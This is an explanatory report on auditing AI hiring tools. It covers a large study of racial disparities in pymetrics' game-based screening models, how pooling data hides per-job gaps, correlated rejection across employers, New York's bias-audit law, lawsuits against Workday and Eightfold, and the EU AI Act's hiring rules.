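### Reviewing a conversation

Someone reviewing an AI interview usually starts from a transcript that already contains the software's mistakes, whereas a résumé reviewer can read everything the AI read. Finding those mistakes requires listening to the recording, which for 500 interviews of 15 minutes each means 125 hours of audio. Few recruiters will do that when a score is already on the screen. On the two hiring platforms that Privacy International tested, the algorithm's assessment appeared by default.

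Recruiters in the call-center experiment had no AI score to copy, which was an advantage, though they gave the AI's interviews less weight than their own. In the University of Georgia's experiments, evaluators who saw an AI's scores discounted their own judgment. To check for copying, an employer could have recruiters score a random sample of interviews before they see the AI's scores. If the recruiters' scores for some group differ from the AI's only when the AI's are hidden, the recruiters are copying.

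### One vendor, 1,746 jobs

Auditors have an advantage over reviewers because they can look at thousands of decisions at once. Software is also easier to audit than a person. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases can be measured under controlled conditions, while a human gatekeeper's reasons are hard to isolate. But auditors still need to get access to the system and make the right comparison.

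*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a vendor of an older generation of hiring tools. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model by comparing the games of at least 50 current employees in the role with those of random players from its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Employers typically reject the rest without a closer look.

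The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 jobs at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest adverse impact ratio was 0.90, above the common 0.8 threshold for concern.

The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately, as US guidelines do. They flagged a job if a group's ratio fell below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of jobs tested. They counted only jobs with at least 30 applicants of known race in the group. By that standard, about 82 of 772 jobs (10.6%) were unfavorable to Black applicants, and about 47 of 883 (5.3%) were unfavorable to Asian applicants.

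These jobs received 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most favored group, 29,320 more applications from Asian candidates and 11,513 more from Black candidates would have advanced. The Asian total is larger because far more Asian candidates applied. The shortfall was about 25% of Asian candidates' applications to these jobs and 29% of Black candidates' applications.

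Pymetrics had tried to prevent this. It tries to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers it paid found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. But a model that passes on its training data can still show adverse impact among actual applicants.

Nobody knows exactly why the gaps arose. In an interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*), Bana guesses that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. Her example is a balloon-popping game that measures risk-taking, since people who have known poverty may see risk differently. She adds that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who probably aren't a very diverse group.

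The study has no data on how well applicants would have done the job, so it can't separate bias from real differences in suitability. It also doesn't compare the tools with human screeners. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, says the tools "increase racial bias," which goes beyond what the study measured. The totals may be too low, because about 60% of applicants gave no race. The totals for the flagged jobs may also be slightly too high, because selecting the largest gaps includes some that are large partly by chance.

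*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. But pymetrics voluntarily shared its data and gave up any right to veto the research, which few vendors would do.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose an employer fills two jobs, and 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each.

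| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 1.0 |

The pooled ratio is perfect even though each job fails the four-fifths rule badly. The success of other group X applicants in job 2 does not help a group X applicant who wants job 1.

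Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job selects 50% of applicants from each group and another selects 10%. If group X sends 50 applications to the first job and 150 to the second, and group Y does the reverse, 20% of X's applications and 40% of Y's succeed. The pooled ratio is 0.5, though the ratio within each job is 1.

Testing each job separately can miss real gaps because the samples are smaller. In the example, a difference of 10 people in 100 only just reaches statistical significance in each job. One remedy is to test each job and then combine the strength of the evidence while ignoring its direction, so that opposite gaps can't cancel. Adding the squared test statistics for the two jobs gives a result that would occur by chance about 2% of the time, whereas the pooled comparison detects no gap.

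Audits can also pool groups, which may matter more for interviews. Say 80% of an employer's Asian applicants are native English speakers and pass an AI interview at the same 30% rate as white applicants. The other 20% have accents the software mishears, and only 10% of that group pass. Overall, 26% of Asian applicants pass, which is 0.87 times the white rate, so an audit by race would not flag a disparity, even though the ratio for applicants with accents is 0.33.

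### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, an applicant may fail for the same reason at each of them. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad result counts at every client the person applies to in that time. It also used 42 of its models at more than one employer.

Among people who applied to four pymetrics jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each job had rejected applicants at random at the overall average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none.

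Few people are in that position. placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]*, a recruiter's critique of the press coverage, reports that 84% of applicants applied to a single job and 0.02% applied to ten. The 0.02% is roughly 670 people, and 4% of them is about 27.

Bommasani and colleagues interpret the excess over chance as an effect of employers sharing one vendor. For comparison, they reanalyzed the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies, where the number of applicants rejected everywhere matched chance almost exactly. The comparison is weak because Kline and colleagues had made their invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Careful human recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues' study therefore shows that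 outcomes were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from sharing a vendor.

The researchers also ran an experiment that would be impossible with human interviewers. They had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people. The least successful applicant was still recommended by 52 models. But applicants would need to apply to about 25 jobs like those they had already tried to cut their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions were independent, ten applications would be enough.

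### What carries over to AI interviewers

An audit's method applies to other settings better than its results do. An AI interviewer usually has a different question guide, cutoff and set of instructions for each client, and adding a company's own text to a prompt can create a racial gap that wasn't there before. A vendor's average across all its clients is therefore a poor guide to bias at any one of them.

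Lockout may work differently in live AI interviews, because each one is a new conversation and language models don't score perfectly consistently. An unlucky applicant gets fresh chances that a stored game score doesn't allow. But a fault in shared software would affect the applicant at every employer that uses it. If someone has a 30% chance of passing an interview at each of four employers, the chance of failing all four is 24%. If all four use a speech recognizer that mishears the applicant and halves the chance of passing each interview to 15%, the chance of failing all four rises to 52%. Neither the applicant nor any of the employers would see the pattern.

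### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace hiring decisions. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary on its website and notify candidates.

Pymetrics went through this process. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers Pymetrics' 2022 applications, pooled across employers, and reports ratios of 0.917 for Asian applicants and 0.915 for Black applicants. The product passed every part of the audit. Pymetrics ran the calculations itself, and BABL AI checked its methods and documents. BABL AI states that it did not certify the tool as free of bias.

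The published summary also appears to contain a labeling mistake. One table lists 197,821 men, but the men in the table that splits applicants by race and gender add up to 237,416. Swapping the labels for men and women in the first table makes both the counts and the selection rates agree. If the labels are wrong, the audit named the wrong sex as slightly disadvantaged.

This procedure did not require a check of each job. Bommasani and colleagues interpreted the city's guidance to mean that auditors should merge a vendor's data from several employers. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to accept an audit without questioning it, and that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

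Many employers post no audit. In a 2024 study cited by Bommasani and colleagues, Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or decided that it didn't apply to them. The term "null compliance" refers to this uncertainty about who has to comply. An employer whose recruiters make the final decision can argue that its software doesn't "substantially assist" them, but Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that such software can still shape the decision.

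An AI interviewer can also fall outside the law simply because it produces no score, classification or recommendation. The voice agent in the Philippine call centers produced none of these, so an employer in New York could use a similar agent without an audit, even though the agent's questions affected who got an offer.

### The Workday case

Applicants can also sue without waiting for a regulator. The most closely watched case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections. In 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can opt into. Workday denies that its tools discriminate,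 and HR Dive described the dispute as ongoing in 2026.

If Workday is found liable, vendors of AI interviewers would have good reason to test their products job by job. A lawsuit can also force a vendor to hand over records covering many employers, so a court could see the kind of pattern that Bommasani and colleagues found. But a lawsuit takes years, and someone first has to suspect the software.

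HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* describes a second case, against Eightfold. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's reports on job seekers resemble credit reports but lack the protections of consumer law. US credit-reporting law lets people see their reports and dispute errors. For interviews, this could be more useful than an audit, because the applicant is often the only person who knows what she said and would immediately spot an error like "had me trained with new hires".

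### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage risks, examine their data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and build in logging. They will also have to design the systems for human oversight and help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and tell candidates about its use.

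The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the start of these duties for hiring systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Bommasani and colleagues, writing in May 2026, give the original date.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as faces or voices, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this to recruitment. The ban could apply to a video interviewer that rates a candidate's enthusiasm from their tone of voice, though not to a résumé ranker.

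The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, so a vendor whose AI only asks questions might argue that the AI merely prepares an assessment. It is unclear how regulators will treat that argument.

### What each would find in an interview

These rules developed around résumé screens and test scores, where the software gets the same kinds of information from everyone. The table compares them with problems specific to conversations.

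| Problem | New York audit | Lawsuit over selection rates | EU duties, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job passes far fewer Black applicants | Only if the auditor separates jobs | Yes, with data for each job | Yes, if the vendor tests each job |
| The software mishears an accent | Only if it produces a racial gap | Possibly, as national-origin discrimination | Yes, if the vendor tests accents |
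| Deaf applicants or people who stutter score low | No | Rarely, because numbers are small | Yes, if the vendor tests for it |
| One group gets fewer follow-up questions | No | Only through its effect on scores | Possibly, from logs |
| One group drops out before the end | No | Possibly | Unlikely |

The New York audit is weakest on the problems most typical of voice interviews. BABL AI's summary lists disability, age and national origin among the characteristics it did not test, because the law requires testing only for sex and race or ethnicity. Its selection rates also include only people who received a score, so they leave out applicants who hung up. A name audit also misses these applicants because it starts with a finished transcript.

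An employer can find some of these problems without waiting for a law. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants past the software to see how they do. For an AI interviewer, that means sending some of the people it would reject to a human interview, without telling the interviewer who they are. If 5% of rejected applicants in one group pass and 15% in another do, the AI is probably turning away good people from the second group. With 200 randomly chosen rejections from each group, the employer would detect a difference that large more than 90% of the time. Applicants who dropped out would need a separate follow-up, because the AI never rejected them.
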